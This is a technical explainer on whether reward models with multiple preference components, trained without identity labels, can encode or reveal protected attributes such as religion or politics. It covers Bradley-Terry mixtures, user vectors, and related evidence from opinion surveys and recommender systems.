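# Protected attributes in preference models trained without identity labels

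## What it means for a preference model to recover a protected attribute

A reward model scores AI responses. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its scores to steer a chatbot. Most reward models have one scoring function for everybody, but some newer ones learn several and give each person a few numbers that set how much each function counts. These numbers may correlate with race, religion, politics or another legally protected characteristic, even if the training data doesn't record who anyone is. If they do, the numbers a company stores about a person's taste in chatbot answers can reveal something that person never disclosed.

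Whether a preference model recovers a protected attribute is an empirical question, but people easily misunderstand each other when they argue about it, because "the model has learned race" can mean several things. Distinguishing these meanings requires a little technical setup.

### How choices become scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with preference comparisons. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers use comparisons because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell out what makes it acceptable (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). A reward model trained on these choices learns to score responses nobody has rated, and the developer tunes a language model to produce responses that score highly.

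The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will be chosen about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the gap matters, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

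### What a single score does with disagreement

Suppose a hundred raters compare a short answer with a long one. Seventy always pick the short answer and thirty always pick the long one. A reward model with one scoring function can do no better than predict a 70% chance that a rater picks the short answer, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two answers' scores. That prediction matches the group's overall choices, but no individual rater picks the short answer 70% of the time. A language model tuned on these scores will lean toward short answers for everyone, including the thirty who prefer long ones. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero, and the reward model treats the two answers as equally good although no rater does. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) use almost exactly this case to motivate their method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback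 with Variational Preference Learning*.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single Bradley–Terry reward, with unlimited data and no restriction on its shape, ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating a rival. Halpern and colleagues point out that this rule tends to favour bland answers, because an answer that most people find tolerable can outrank one with strong supporters and strong opponents.

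A minority can lose a good deal this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore mentions it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who needed it. The raters' income affected the feedback but was not an input to the model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a variable "hidden context". Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on the gap between the single reward and a group's own reward. The bound grows as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. In their experiment on film reviews, a majority of simulated raters cared about positive sentiment and a minority about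 brevity. The tuned model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

The evidence suggests that most disagreement between raters is not just noise, which weakens the case for averaging their judgements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets and found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Standard reward models still predicted a clear winner on these pairs, much as they did where raters agreed. These results also call for caution when looking for protected attributes, because a model that learns to distinguish raters may mostly be learning which of them like long answers.

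Some preference models learn several reward functions, called components. Each rater has a user vector, the numbers that set how much each component counts for that person. In the simplest version, an answer's score is the weighted sum of its component scores. Suppose one component gives the short answer 2 points and the long answer 0, while another does the reverse. For a rater with user vector (0.9, 0.1), the short answer scores 1.8 and the long one 0.2, so the predicted chance of picking the short answer is σ(1.6), or about 83%. For a rater with (0.1, 0.9), it is about 17%. Raters whom the model treats as having similar preferences form a preference cluster.

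None of this requires a name or a questionnaire. Poddar and colleagues infer their version of the user vector from a few choices by the same person, with no personal information. The vector may not hold much information, however. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the personal part of the weights did not reliably improve accuracy on test data kept out of training, using two large datasets of real preferences.

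### Protected attribute, proxy, recovery

A protected attribute is a characteristic that discrimination or privacy law singles out. The lists differ by jurisdiction, and politics is on some but not others. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include race, religion or belief, and "political or any other opinion" (full list in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21*). American federal employment law covers race, religion, sex, age from 40 and several other grounds, but not politics, according to *Who is protected from employment discrimination?*, a guide from the EEOC, which enforces that law. If an auditor finds that a component tracks party affiliation, the legal significance therefore depends on where the raters live and what the system does.

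A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Postcode is the textbook example, since it predicts ethnicity in a segregated city. Proxies can also be composite. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts a name on a résumé, which may reveal gender by itself, with a browsing history, whose entries reveal it only in combination. A user vector would be a composite proxy.

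A preference model recovers a protected attribute when the attribute can be predicted better from a person's component or user vector than from its base rate alone, which is its share of the population. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a religious minority, but 25% of the raters in one preference cluster do. This counts as recovery because the odds of belonging to the minority are three times as high in the cluster, at 1:3 instead of 1:9. Plain accuracy would miss this effect, because the best yes-or-no guess for every person in the cluster is still "no", as it was without the cluster information.

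The same problem affects fixed thresholds. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) calculates how strong the evidence must be to establish with 95% certainty that someone belongs to a group. It must multiply the odds by 19 if the group makes up half the population, and by about 614 if it makes up 3%. An audit that flags a feature only at 95% certainty will therefore clear nearly every feature when the group is a small minority. Sharma proposes requiring the same strength of evidence for every group instead.

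A protected attribute can be recovered to different degrees, and weak recovery is common. Tschantz (2022) warns in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy. A finding that recovery beats the base rate is, by itself, little more than a reason to look further.

### Resemblance, recovery and unequal treatment

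Someone who reports that a preference model "encodes" religion may be making any of these claims:

- Resemblance: a component's preferences look like the average opinion of a religious group.
- Recovery: a person's component or user vector predicts that person's religion.
- Unequal treatment: the system behaves differently toward people because of their religion.

It is tempting to slide down the list, as if each claim brought the next along with it. It doesn't.

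Resemblance compares averages, and averages can differ while individuals overlap almost completely. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports from survey data that politics explains only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans. If two camps were equally large and a yes-or-no question split the population evenly, a share of 1.5% would mean that about 56% of one camp said yes, against 44% of the other. Even though a component could reproduce the first camp's average perfectly, an observer who used the answer to guess a person's camp would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

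But a user vector combines many choices, so weak signals add up. If the same person answered fifty such questions, and the answers were independent within each camp, a simple count would pick the right camp about 80% of the time. Real answers are correlated, so the gain would usually be smaller. Even so, small group differences on single questions don't guarantee weak recovery, so recovery has to be measured.

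The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested its relevance with 5,002 annotators who had rated online comments for toxicity. Adding layers for gender, age, education or sexual orientation to a model that already had a separate layer for each annotator did not significantly improve predictions, and randomly shuffled groups did just as well. The experiment shows that a group's average is a poor guide to its individual members, but it leaves open whether their choices reveal their group. The model could already learn from each annotator's own choices, so the group layers may have been redundant rather than uninformative. If they were redundant, the choices already contained whatever information the group labels could offer.

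A component can also recover a protected attribute without resembling the group's average member. Suppose half the raters are over 60, and 30% of the older raters but only 10% of the younger ones prefer long, formal answers. A component for long, formal answers does not resemble the average older rater, since 70% of older raters prefer the opposite, yet three quarters of the people who rely on it are over 60. An auditor who only compared components with group averages would miss it. Sharma notes more generally that a feature may completely expose part of a group while revealing little about the rest.

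Groups formed from people's opinions can partly follow demographic lines. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2023) clustered Americans by their survey answers alone. Some clusters leaned Republican and one was mostly Black and Hispanic, but all of them contained a mixture of demographic groups. A component of a preference model may also match no social group at all. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress that a component can predict people's comparisons well without being a stable community or value. They also warn that a model can match the overall average while getting each group wrong. If two equally sized groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly.

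A preference model can recover a protected attribute without treating users unequally. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, the extent to which the attribute can be recreated from a feature, from proxy use, the extent to which the feature shapes the output. In the paper's example, an algorithm could probably predict skin colour from face photographs, but a system built on the photographs does not necessarily use that ability against anyone. Similarly, a company might fit user vectors during training and then ship a chatbot that uses the average vector for everybody. The stored vectors may still predict religion, and that may be a serious privacy problem, but every user gets the same chatbot.

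Even where user vectors shape the replies, a difference between groups does not show that the system treats users differently because of a protected attribute. If older users like short answers more often than younger users do, and the system gives short answers to those who like them, older users will get shorter answers on average. Tschantz distinguishes between a difference in outcomes, the use of a proxy, and whether using the proxy caused the difference. He finds no single correct definition of proxy discrimination. Which versions are unlawful depends on the jurisdiction.

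A group can also fare worse when no part of the model recovers the protected attribute. The Pell Grant chatbot has one reward function and no user vectors from which to predict a customer's income, yet it still fails low-income students. Going back to a single reward function therefore removes the risk that user vectors reveal a protected attribute, but it restores the older risk of serving some groups worse.

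### Why leaving out the labels does not settle it

Developers sometimes answer these concerns by saying that they trained the model without identity labels. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and tend to distrust it, because other features can carry the same information as the labels.

A preference model forms a component wherever a set of raters chooses alike, so if a group's members tend to choose alike, a component can come to reflect their shared preferences even if nobody recorded who belongs to the group. Recovering the attribute requires labels for only some raters, and only after the model is trained. Someone who has the user vectors and knows the religion of a few hundred raters can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal numbers, and apply it to everyone else. This is attribute inference, the prediction of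 an undisclosed characteristic from other data about the person. The chatbot responds to the user vector, so it could treat members of the group differently without the label.

Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld age and income from World Values Survey answers and American census records, built a map of the respondents from the remaining data, and compared the map with the withheld attributes. The correlation along one axis reached 0.85, while five standard methods applied to the same data never exceeded 0.44. So a withheld attribute can be recovered strongly, and how strongly depends on the method as well as the data. The 0.85 should not be applied to reward models, because survey answers and census records probably contain far more about a person's life than a few dozen choices between chatbot replies.

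Missing identity labels make it harder to tell whether user vectors encode a protected attribute, because a developer who never collected users' religions, for example, has nothing to check the vectors against. The lack of labels is not evidence that the attribute is encoded, either.

### Who has reason to check

The distinctions between resemblance, recovery and unequal treatment matter most to developers, who hold the user vectors and can change the model. A resemblance may require only a careful label on a chart, whereas recovery affects who may see the vectors and how long the company keeps them. Outside auditors need the same distinctions to know what access to request. They can study resemblance using published components, but they need individual vectors and at least some attribute labels to study recovery, and the deployed system's actual outputs to study unequal treatment.

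Regulators care most about treatment and privacy, but they leave much unspecified. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, cites research on lending in which institutions sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists without a concrete metric from regulators. Preference models are newer than credit scores, so the guidance for them is probably no better.

The raters have the most personal stake but the least information. Someone who spent an afternoon choosing between chatbot answers about taxes, prayer or policing may have a stored user vector without knowing that such vectors exist, and cannot test what it predicts.

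## How models form preference components, and why these can follow group lines

Whether a developer holds a user vector for each rater depends on how the model learns its components. Most designs need a rater number, or some other way to link each person's choices, so that the model can sort people by their preferences.

### Expectation-maximisation

A mixture model assumes that every rater belongs to one of a few hidden types, each with its own reward function. The developer starts out knowing neither the raters' types nor the reward functions, but either would be easy to estimate given the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) therefore starts from a rough guess and alternates between estimating the types and estimating the reward functions until the estimates stop changing.

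The expectation step, or E-step, holds the components fixed and computes how probable each type is for each rater:

γ(i, k) = η(k) · L(i, k) / [η(1) · L(i, 1) + … + η(K) · L(i, K)]

Here η(k) is the estimated share of raters who belong to type k. L(i, k) is the probability of all of rater i's choices under component k, calculated by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the individual choices. γ(i, k) is the posterior probability that rater i belongs to type k, given their choices.

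The maximisation step, or M-step, holds these probabilities fixed and updates the rest. Each share η(k) becomes the average of γ(i, k) over all raters. Each component k then trains on every rater's comparisons, with rater i's comparisons weighted by γ(i, k).

Suppose a rater made three choices, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under component 1 and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 under component 2. The products are 0.336 and 0.06. If both components are equally common, the rater belongs to component 1 with probability 0.336 / 0.396, or about 0.85. In the M-step, the rater's choices get a weight of 0.85 in training component 1 and 0.15 in training component 2.

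*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) presents EM-DPO, which uses these two steps. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each component is therefore a whole language model, and its implicit reward for an answer depends on how much more probable it makes that answer than the starting model did. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, has a simpler E-step. It assigns each rater entirely to the component under which their choices are most probable, and each component then trains only on its own raters' choices. The rater in the example would count only as type 1.

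Both methods produce a record for each rater. EM-DPO outputs the full table of γ values, which gives every rater a user vector of K probabilities. MaxMin-RLHF gives each rater one cluster label, which is coarser but may still predict a protected attribute. If the record were deleted, it could be recreated by using the trained components to classify any person whose choices are available. Chakraborty and colleagues used their trained components to assign new raters to clusters.

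Expectation-maximization (EM) tends to divide raters in whatever way makes their choices easiest to predict, so its components can follow group lines without any identity labels. Chakraborty and colleagues name race, ethnicity, age and gender as sources of differing preferences, but their experiment can't show that components follow these attributes, because GPT-4 simulated the raters. Thirty simulated raters followed one preference prompt and thirty followed another. EM had sorted all of them correctly after four iterations, but real people rarely differ so cleanly.

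A small study of real raters found much weaker divisions. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) split 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. Separate reward models for the two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for a single model. Some raters had similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. But each vector had only eight numbers, and about one of the 210 pairs would reach 0.80 by chance if the vectors pointed in random directions.

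EM can produce different components depending on its starting guess. Chidambaram and colleagues get theirs from an ordinary clustering algorithm, and suggest that annotator demographics might give a more robust start. A developer who followed that suggestion would steer the components toward demographic lines, even if the later steps never used demographic labels. An auditor should therefore ask how the starting guess was chosen.

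### What the comparisons can and cannot identify

EM returns as many components as the developer asks for, even if the data don't determine what they should be. Chidambaram and colleagues worked out when the data do determine them. They assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance or style, with weights that differ from person to person. They ask whether the distribution of these weights across the population can be inferred from people's choices.

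If each person makes a single choice between two answers, even infinitely many people are not enough to identify the preference components. Suppose half the raters like religious language and the other half dislike it equally strongly. For any pair of answers, if one half prefers the first answer with probability σ(t), the other half prefers it with probability σ(−t). Because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, each answer wins half the time overall. A population split in the same way over long answers, or one with no preferences, would produce the same data.

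A single choice among three answers can reveal a division among raters that pairs of answers would hide, because divided raters seldom choose the middle answer. Suppose the answers contain much religious language, some, or none, and that these amounts count as 1, 0 and −1. Half the raters give the feature a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. If the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e raised to its reward, each half picks its favourite 87% of the time and the middle answer 12% of the time. Raters with no preferences would pick the middle answer a third of the time.

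The three-answer result comes from econometrics. It requires that the answers vary enough along every feature, and that the prompts and answers a person sees are unrelated to that person's preferences. Randomly assigning prompts to paid annotators satisfies the second condition. Ordinary users who write their own prompts probably violate it, since religious users, for example, may ask more questions about religion.

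Many two-way choices by the same person can also reveal that person's weights, if the comparisons are varied enough. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of weights, so learning a person's weights from scratch in a realistic reward model would require a very large number of choices from that person. Placing a person among a few components that the model has already learned takes far fewer.

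Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each rater made one choice. When raters chose between two options, the best component for each of the opposite personalities predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly. With three options, both figures rose to 58%. Models trained on the true personality labels reached 76% and 77%, so the third option closed only a small part of the gap.

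Another EM-DPO experiment comes closer to protected attributes. It simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan by drawing each rater's answers to 32 poll questions from their country's actual results. The best EM-DPO component for each country predicted between 71% and 77% of choices, about as well as models trained with country labels. But a single model for all raters predicted 68% to 75%, and did slightly better than EM-DPO for Indonesia and Mexico. The experiment also picked the best component for each country afterwards and didn't measure whether raters from the same country were placed in the same cluster, so it isn't evidence that EM-DPO recovers the country groups.

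### Shared components with user vectors

People rarely fit one type. A rater may share one group's preference for short answers and another's for cautious ones, so several model designs describe each person as a blend of shared components.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents answers as points in a space and gives each rater an ideal point, so that raters tend to pick the answer closer to their own. The model learns a few prototype points, and each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of them. A rater with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, for example, has an ideal point halfway between two prototypes. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so the same rater can favour brevity in one conversation and detail in another. *PAL* justifies sharing prototypes across raters by arguing that subgroups of people have preferences in common because of demographics,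 education or culture. If that is right, a demographic pattern would appear in the weights.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer with a weighted sum of component scores, using different weights for each rater. In the simplest version, each component is a learned linear function of the internal numbers that an existing reward model computes for the answer. Training adjusts the components and all the raters' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, only the weights need fitting, so a handful of comparisons can suffice. Bose and colleagues report that the method predicts new users' choices better than earlier methods.

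Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also use a weighted sum, but after each choice a new user makes, their algorithm selects the next pair of answers to be the one for which its prediction is most uncertain. It needs only 10 to 20 questions to estimate the user's weights.

All three designs use the user vector in normal operation, so a company that personalises answers this way must either store the vector or recompute it from stored choices.

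Auditors should be careful about interpreting a single number in a user's vector. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that their factorisation is not unique, because different components with different weights can give exactly the same rewards. Suppose two raters have user vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If we replace the two components with half their sum and half their difference, the vectors become (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), and every prediction stays the same. Both numbers originally distinguished the raters, but now only the second does.

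An audit that tested only the first number could find a correlation with religion in the original vector but not in the rewritten one. A probe that uses the whole vector avoids this problem because both vectors contain the same information. LoRe's weights must be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out this rewriting but not all others.

### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning, a method from Poddar and colleagues, trains an encoder instead of fitting a separate set of weights for each rater. The encoder is a network that takes several comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over a user variable, z. The reward model then scores answers using both the text and a value of z drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises distributions that stray far from a common default. This penalty limits how much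 information z can hold about any one person, but it doesn't specifically target protected attributes.

Poddar and colleagues note that collecting several comparisons from one annotator is easy when annotators work in batches. The method doesn't need to store user vectors, because anyone with the encoder and a person's past comparisons can compute that person's vector, z, on demand. An auditor who finds no stored vectors should therefore still ask whether the company keeps the encoder and the comparisons.

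The encoder takes the prompts and answers as input along with the choices, so if users write their own prompts, z could reflect what they asked about as well as what they preferred. Someone who often asks about fasting during Ramadan might have an unusual z even if their choices were typical. EM-DPO's E-step, by contrast, leaves out the probability of seeing each prompt, on the assumption that prompts are unrelated to type.

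### Prompt-dependent mixtures

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weights depend on the prompt instead of the person. The chance that A beats B on prompt x is

P(A preferred to B | x) = Σ f(k, x) · σ(r(k, x, A) − r(k, x, B))

where the sum runs over the components, r(k, x, A) is component k's score for answer A, and f(k, x) is its weight on that prompt. One component might dominate on coding questions and another on requests for advice. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with no rater number. At this stage, two people who send the same prompt get the same weights, so the model has no user vector from which to predict anything about either of them.

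The components may also have little to do with social groups. Shen and colleagues built the comparisons in two of their training datasets from ratings of the same answers on several quality dimensions, then mixed the dimensions together. The disagreements in that data are therefore between criteria, not necessarily between people. For example, one answer may score higher than another on one dimension but lower on a second.

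A second training stage can reintroduce personal information. It adds a router, a network that adjusts the components' weights using extra context, which Shen and colleagues say can include demographics and interaction history. The router learns from a small set of comparisons with this context attached. Training raises the weights of components that predicted a choice well, lowers the weights of those that predicted it badly, and teaches the router to reproduce the adjusted weights.

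If the context describes the user, the router's output is effectively a user vector. If the context includes demographics, the system uses identity labels, even if the first stage did not. An audit of the first stage alone would miss both problems.

### Ensembles without rater identifiers

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need to know which choices came from the same person. For each pair of answers, the method uses only the fraction of raters who preferred each one. It learns an ensemble, a small set of reward functions whose weights sum to one. The goal is pairwise calibration, meaning that if 70% of raters prefer answer A, the reward functions that rank A higher should carry 70% of the weight.

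The algorithm adds one reward function at a time. The first trains on the observed vote shares, and each later one trains on the error that remains. After each addition, the algorithm readjusts all the weights. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward functions matched the vote shares on held-out data better than any reward function that always picks one answer could. That is a fairly weak baseline, however, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts probabilities and might come closer. In one dataset, the votes came from models, not people.

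Training in this design produces no cluster labels or user vectors that link people to components, so nobody can use them to predict a rater's religion. The components could still resemble group opinions, because the vote shares combine the choices of people who belong to groups. If most disagreement on political prompts is between two parties, one reward function may come to favour the answers that one party prefers.

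But such a resemblance would be weak evidence about actual groups. Halpern and colleagues stress that infinitely many mixtures of rater preferences can produce the same vote shares, so the ensemble cannot reconstruct hidden groups. Suppose raters split evenly on both a gun control prompt and a school prayer prompt, and everyone who picks A on one picks A on the other. An ensemble with one function that favours A on both prompts and another that favours B on both is perfectly calibrated. An ensemble with one function that favours A only on gun control and another that favours A only on school prayer is also perfectly calibrated, even though no rater holds either combination of views. Similar wording across prompts may push a neural network toward one of these ensembles, but both fit the vote shares equally well.

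Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can prune the reward functions that disagree most with the population while keeping the ensemble nearly calibrated. A reward function that closely matches the preferences of a small, distinctive minority is a likely candidate for pruning. Removing it would make it less likely that any component resembles that minority, but the ensemble would also represent the minority less well.

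Deploying the ensemble can reintroduce personal information. Halpern and colleagues describe one mode that draws a component at random for each request, which requires no knowledge of the user. In another, the system selects the component that best fits a preference the user has declared. A log of those selections would link people to components. A company could also collect several choices from a user and run a single E-step on the finished ensemble to compute a vector for that user.

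Some developers want only the population's average preference and don't need components. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that changing the training loss can recover how the average person would rank answers, without tracking individuals. The proof assumes that individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In the paper's simulations, disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% under standard training to 8%.

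Developers have a reason to link a user's choices even without such an assumption. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) starts from an earlier finding that one comparison per user may not identify the answer with the highest average score, however many users take part. The paper shows that repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task solve this problem, and that one of its algorithms needs only a constant number on average. The resulting ranking describes the whole population, but it requires recording several choices from the same person.

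### From a person's choices to a person's group

To see how much linked choices can reveal, suppose a model has two equally likely components that differ only on political prompts, which make up a tenth of all prompts. On those prompts, raters choose response A with probability 0.7 if they follow the first component and 0.3 if they follow the second.

Each time a rater picks A on a political prompt, the log-odds in favour of the first component rise by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, and they fall by the same amount each time the rater picks B. Comparisons on other prompts do not change the log-odds. A rater who follows the first component picks A 70% of the time, so the average gain per political comparison is 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.34 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

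Fifty comparisons include about five political ones, which together add an average of 1.7 nats of evidence and give the true component a posterior probability of σ(1.7), or about 0.84. Two hundred comparisons include about twenty political ones, which add an average of 6.8 nats and raise the posterior to about 0.999.

Those figures describe a rater whose choices match the average exactly, but some raters will by chance choose differently from their own component. With five political comparisons, about 16% of raters pick the other side's answer more often than their own, and the model places them in the wrong component. With twenty, the model still misplaces about 3%, assuming ties go either way equally often. This error rate is small, but far higher than a posterior of 0.999 might suggest.

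A rater's component is only partial evidence of their group. Suppose 80% of group X and 30% of an equally large group Y belong to the first component. (This component then contains 55% of raters instead of half, which changes the figures above only slightly.) For every 80 members of X in the component, there are 30 members of Y. Even if the model assigned a rater to this component with probability 1, the chance that the rater came from group X would be 80 / 110, or about 73%.

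The figure is lower still when the model is uncertain which component a rater belongs to. Among raters whom the model places in the first component after 50 comparisons, about 66% belong to group X. After 200 comparisons, about 71% do. Both shares count as recovery because they exceed the 50% base rate, but quadrupling the data adds only about five percentage points, and more data cannot raise the share above 73%.

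### What raises recovery

Divisive prompts make every comparison more informative. In the example, ten political comparisons would give a posterior of about 0.97, while ten prompts from the ordinary mix would include only one political comparison. The strength of the division matters even more. If the two components chose A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each political comparison would add 1.76 nats, about five times as much as in the example.

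Systems that choose their own questions therefore deserve close attention. Poddar and colleagues select the comparisons that reveal the most about z, and in simulated robot tasks this achieved the same performance with half as many queries. A similar algorithm for a chatbot would ask about whatever divided its users most. For some populations that could be politics or religion, even without instructions to ask about them. Strict rating guidelines probably reduce these divisions in the data. *PAL* concludes that existing datasets, which rely on rigid rubrics, remove many of the differences between people.

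Many comparisons per person help a model identify each rater's preference component more reliably. A paid annotator who makes thousands of choices is therefore more exposed than a user who occasionally chooses between two answers. More comparisons add little once the model has identified the rater's component.

More components can raise that ceiling by separating patterns that a smaller model has to merge or ignore. Suppose raters also differ mildly over length, in a way unrelated to their politics. On half of all prompts, one half of the raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time. With many comparisons per person, separating the raters by length preference improves the average log-probability of a choice by 0.010 nats, and separating them by politics improves it by 0.008. A model with two components will therefore tend to capture the length difference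 and miss the political one, while a model with four can represent both.

Extra components can also expose some people much more than others. For example, the first component, with its 80 members of X for every 30 of Y, could split into one part with 50 members of X and 5 of Y and another with 30 of X and 25 of Y. A rater in the first part would then have a 91% probability of belonging to X, while a rater in the second would have only a 55% probability.

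But the model has to be able to learn the additional components. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a Bradley–Terry mixture on simulated data with known components. The method usually recovered them but failed when there were many components with highly correlated scores, and when noise dominated the choices. Correlated components are likely in practice, since people with different values still agree about most answers.

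There are also mathematical limits on mixtures of Plackett–Luce models, which extend Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), rankings of ten items cannot always determine a mixture of six or more components, although they can determine up to 24 components for almost all parameter values. An auditor who finds a strong association in a model with many components should therefore check that it reappears when the developer retrains the model.

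Finally, how well a person's group can be inferred depends on how differently the groups are spread across the components. If 95% of group X and 5% of group Y belonged to the first component, and the groups were the same size, someone known to belong to it would have a 95% chance of being in group X. If the same share of both groups belonged to it, knowing a person's component would reveal nothing about their group, however many comparisons they made. The groups' sizes matter too. With the original shares of 80% and 30%, but with group X making up only a tenth of the population, knowing that someone belonged to the first component would raise their chance of being in group X from 10% to about 23%.

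## Evidence from opinion surveys and recommender systems

Researchers were inferring people's identities from their preferences long before reward models had user vectors. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and from recommender systems, which suggest films, products or posts. Many of these studies use much the same mathematics as a reward model with several components. They also record who at least some of the participants are, which reward-model data usually do not.

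### Clusters of opinion in American surveys

Li and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Maryland, clustered people using OpinionQA, a dataset covering 18,339 Americans and 1,476 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls. The topics include guns, immigration and family life. OpinionQA records each person's race, religion, party and other traits, but the researchers did not use these to form the clusters.

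They first turned every answer into a number between 0 and 1. "Worry a lot", "worry a little" and "not worry at all", for example, became 0, 0.5 and 1. They then used matrix factorisation, which gives each person and each question a list of numbers, in this case 16, and predicts an answer by multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up the results:

predicted answer of person i to question j = u(i, 1) · q(j, 1) + … + u(i, 16) · q(j, 16)

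Training adjusts the u and q values to minimise the squared error on the answers people gave. Nobody decides in advance what the 16 numbers mean. If people who oppose gun control also tend to oppose immigration, the same few numbers can predict both answers, so these people end up with similar vectors. LoRe, the reward model with weighted components, uses the same kind of sum but replaces the question's numbers with component scores.

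Finally, Li and colleagues grouped people using k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. To choose k, they replaced each person's vector with the centre of their cluster and measured how much worse the predictions became. They chose six clusters, following the usual rule of thumb of stopping when adding clusters starts to bring much smaller improvements.

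Li and colleagues looked at who was in each cluster only after forming the clusters. Two clusters leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic. One was mostly Black and Hispanic, while the other five were mostly white, like the sample as a whole. The clusters also differed in education. These differences count as recovery, but Li and colleagues stress that every cluster was demographically mixed, and take this as a reason to define groups by opinion instead of demographics. They did not train a probe on the 16 numbers in each person's vector, so the study does not show how accurately those numbers would predict race or party.

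The clusters were about as useful as party labels for predicting opinions. When the researchers gave a small language model the average vector of a person's cluster, it correctly predicted 55.6% of that person's answers. Accuracy was 55.2% with the average vector for the person's party, 53.0% with the average for their race, and 60.0% with the person's own vector. These figures don't show that the clusters follow party lines, because two ways of dividing a population can predict opinions equally well and still group people differently.

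One of the two Republican-leaning clusters looks suspicious. According to the published figures, 95% of its members consider gun ownership very important to their identity, but 99% would also make admitting more legal immigrants a top priority, and 98% think a non-white majority by 2050 would be a very good thing. For all nine items the paper lists for this cluster, the most common answer is at the top of the scale. The figures for the whole population are also odd, since they imply that 20% of Americans think it is always acceptable for a white person to use the n-word.

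These are probably the model's predictions for questions that many participants never answered. If the first option is coded as 0, the model will assign that option on every question to anyone whose vector is close to zero, whatever they believe. The cluster may therefore reflect missing data more than a political outlook, which an auditor who named it after its members' party would have missed.

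### Facebook Likes

In the best-known study of this kind, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, covering 55,814 pages. They compressed the data into 100 components with singular value decomposition, a relative of matrix factorisation that needs no labels. For each attribute, they then trained a simple classifier on the components, using the volunteers whose attribute they knew. An auditor would follow the same two steps with a reward model, taking components learned without labels and training a probe on them.

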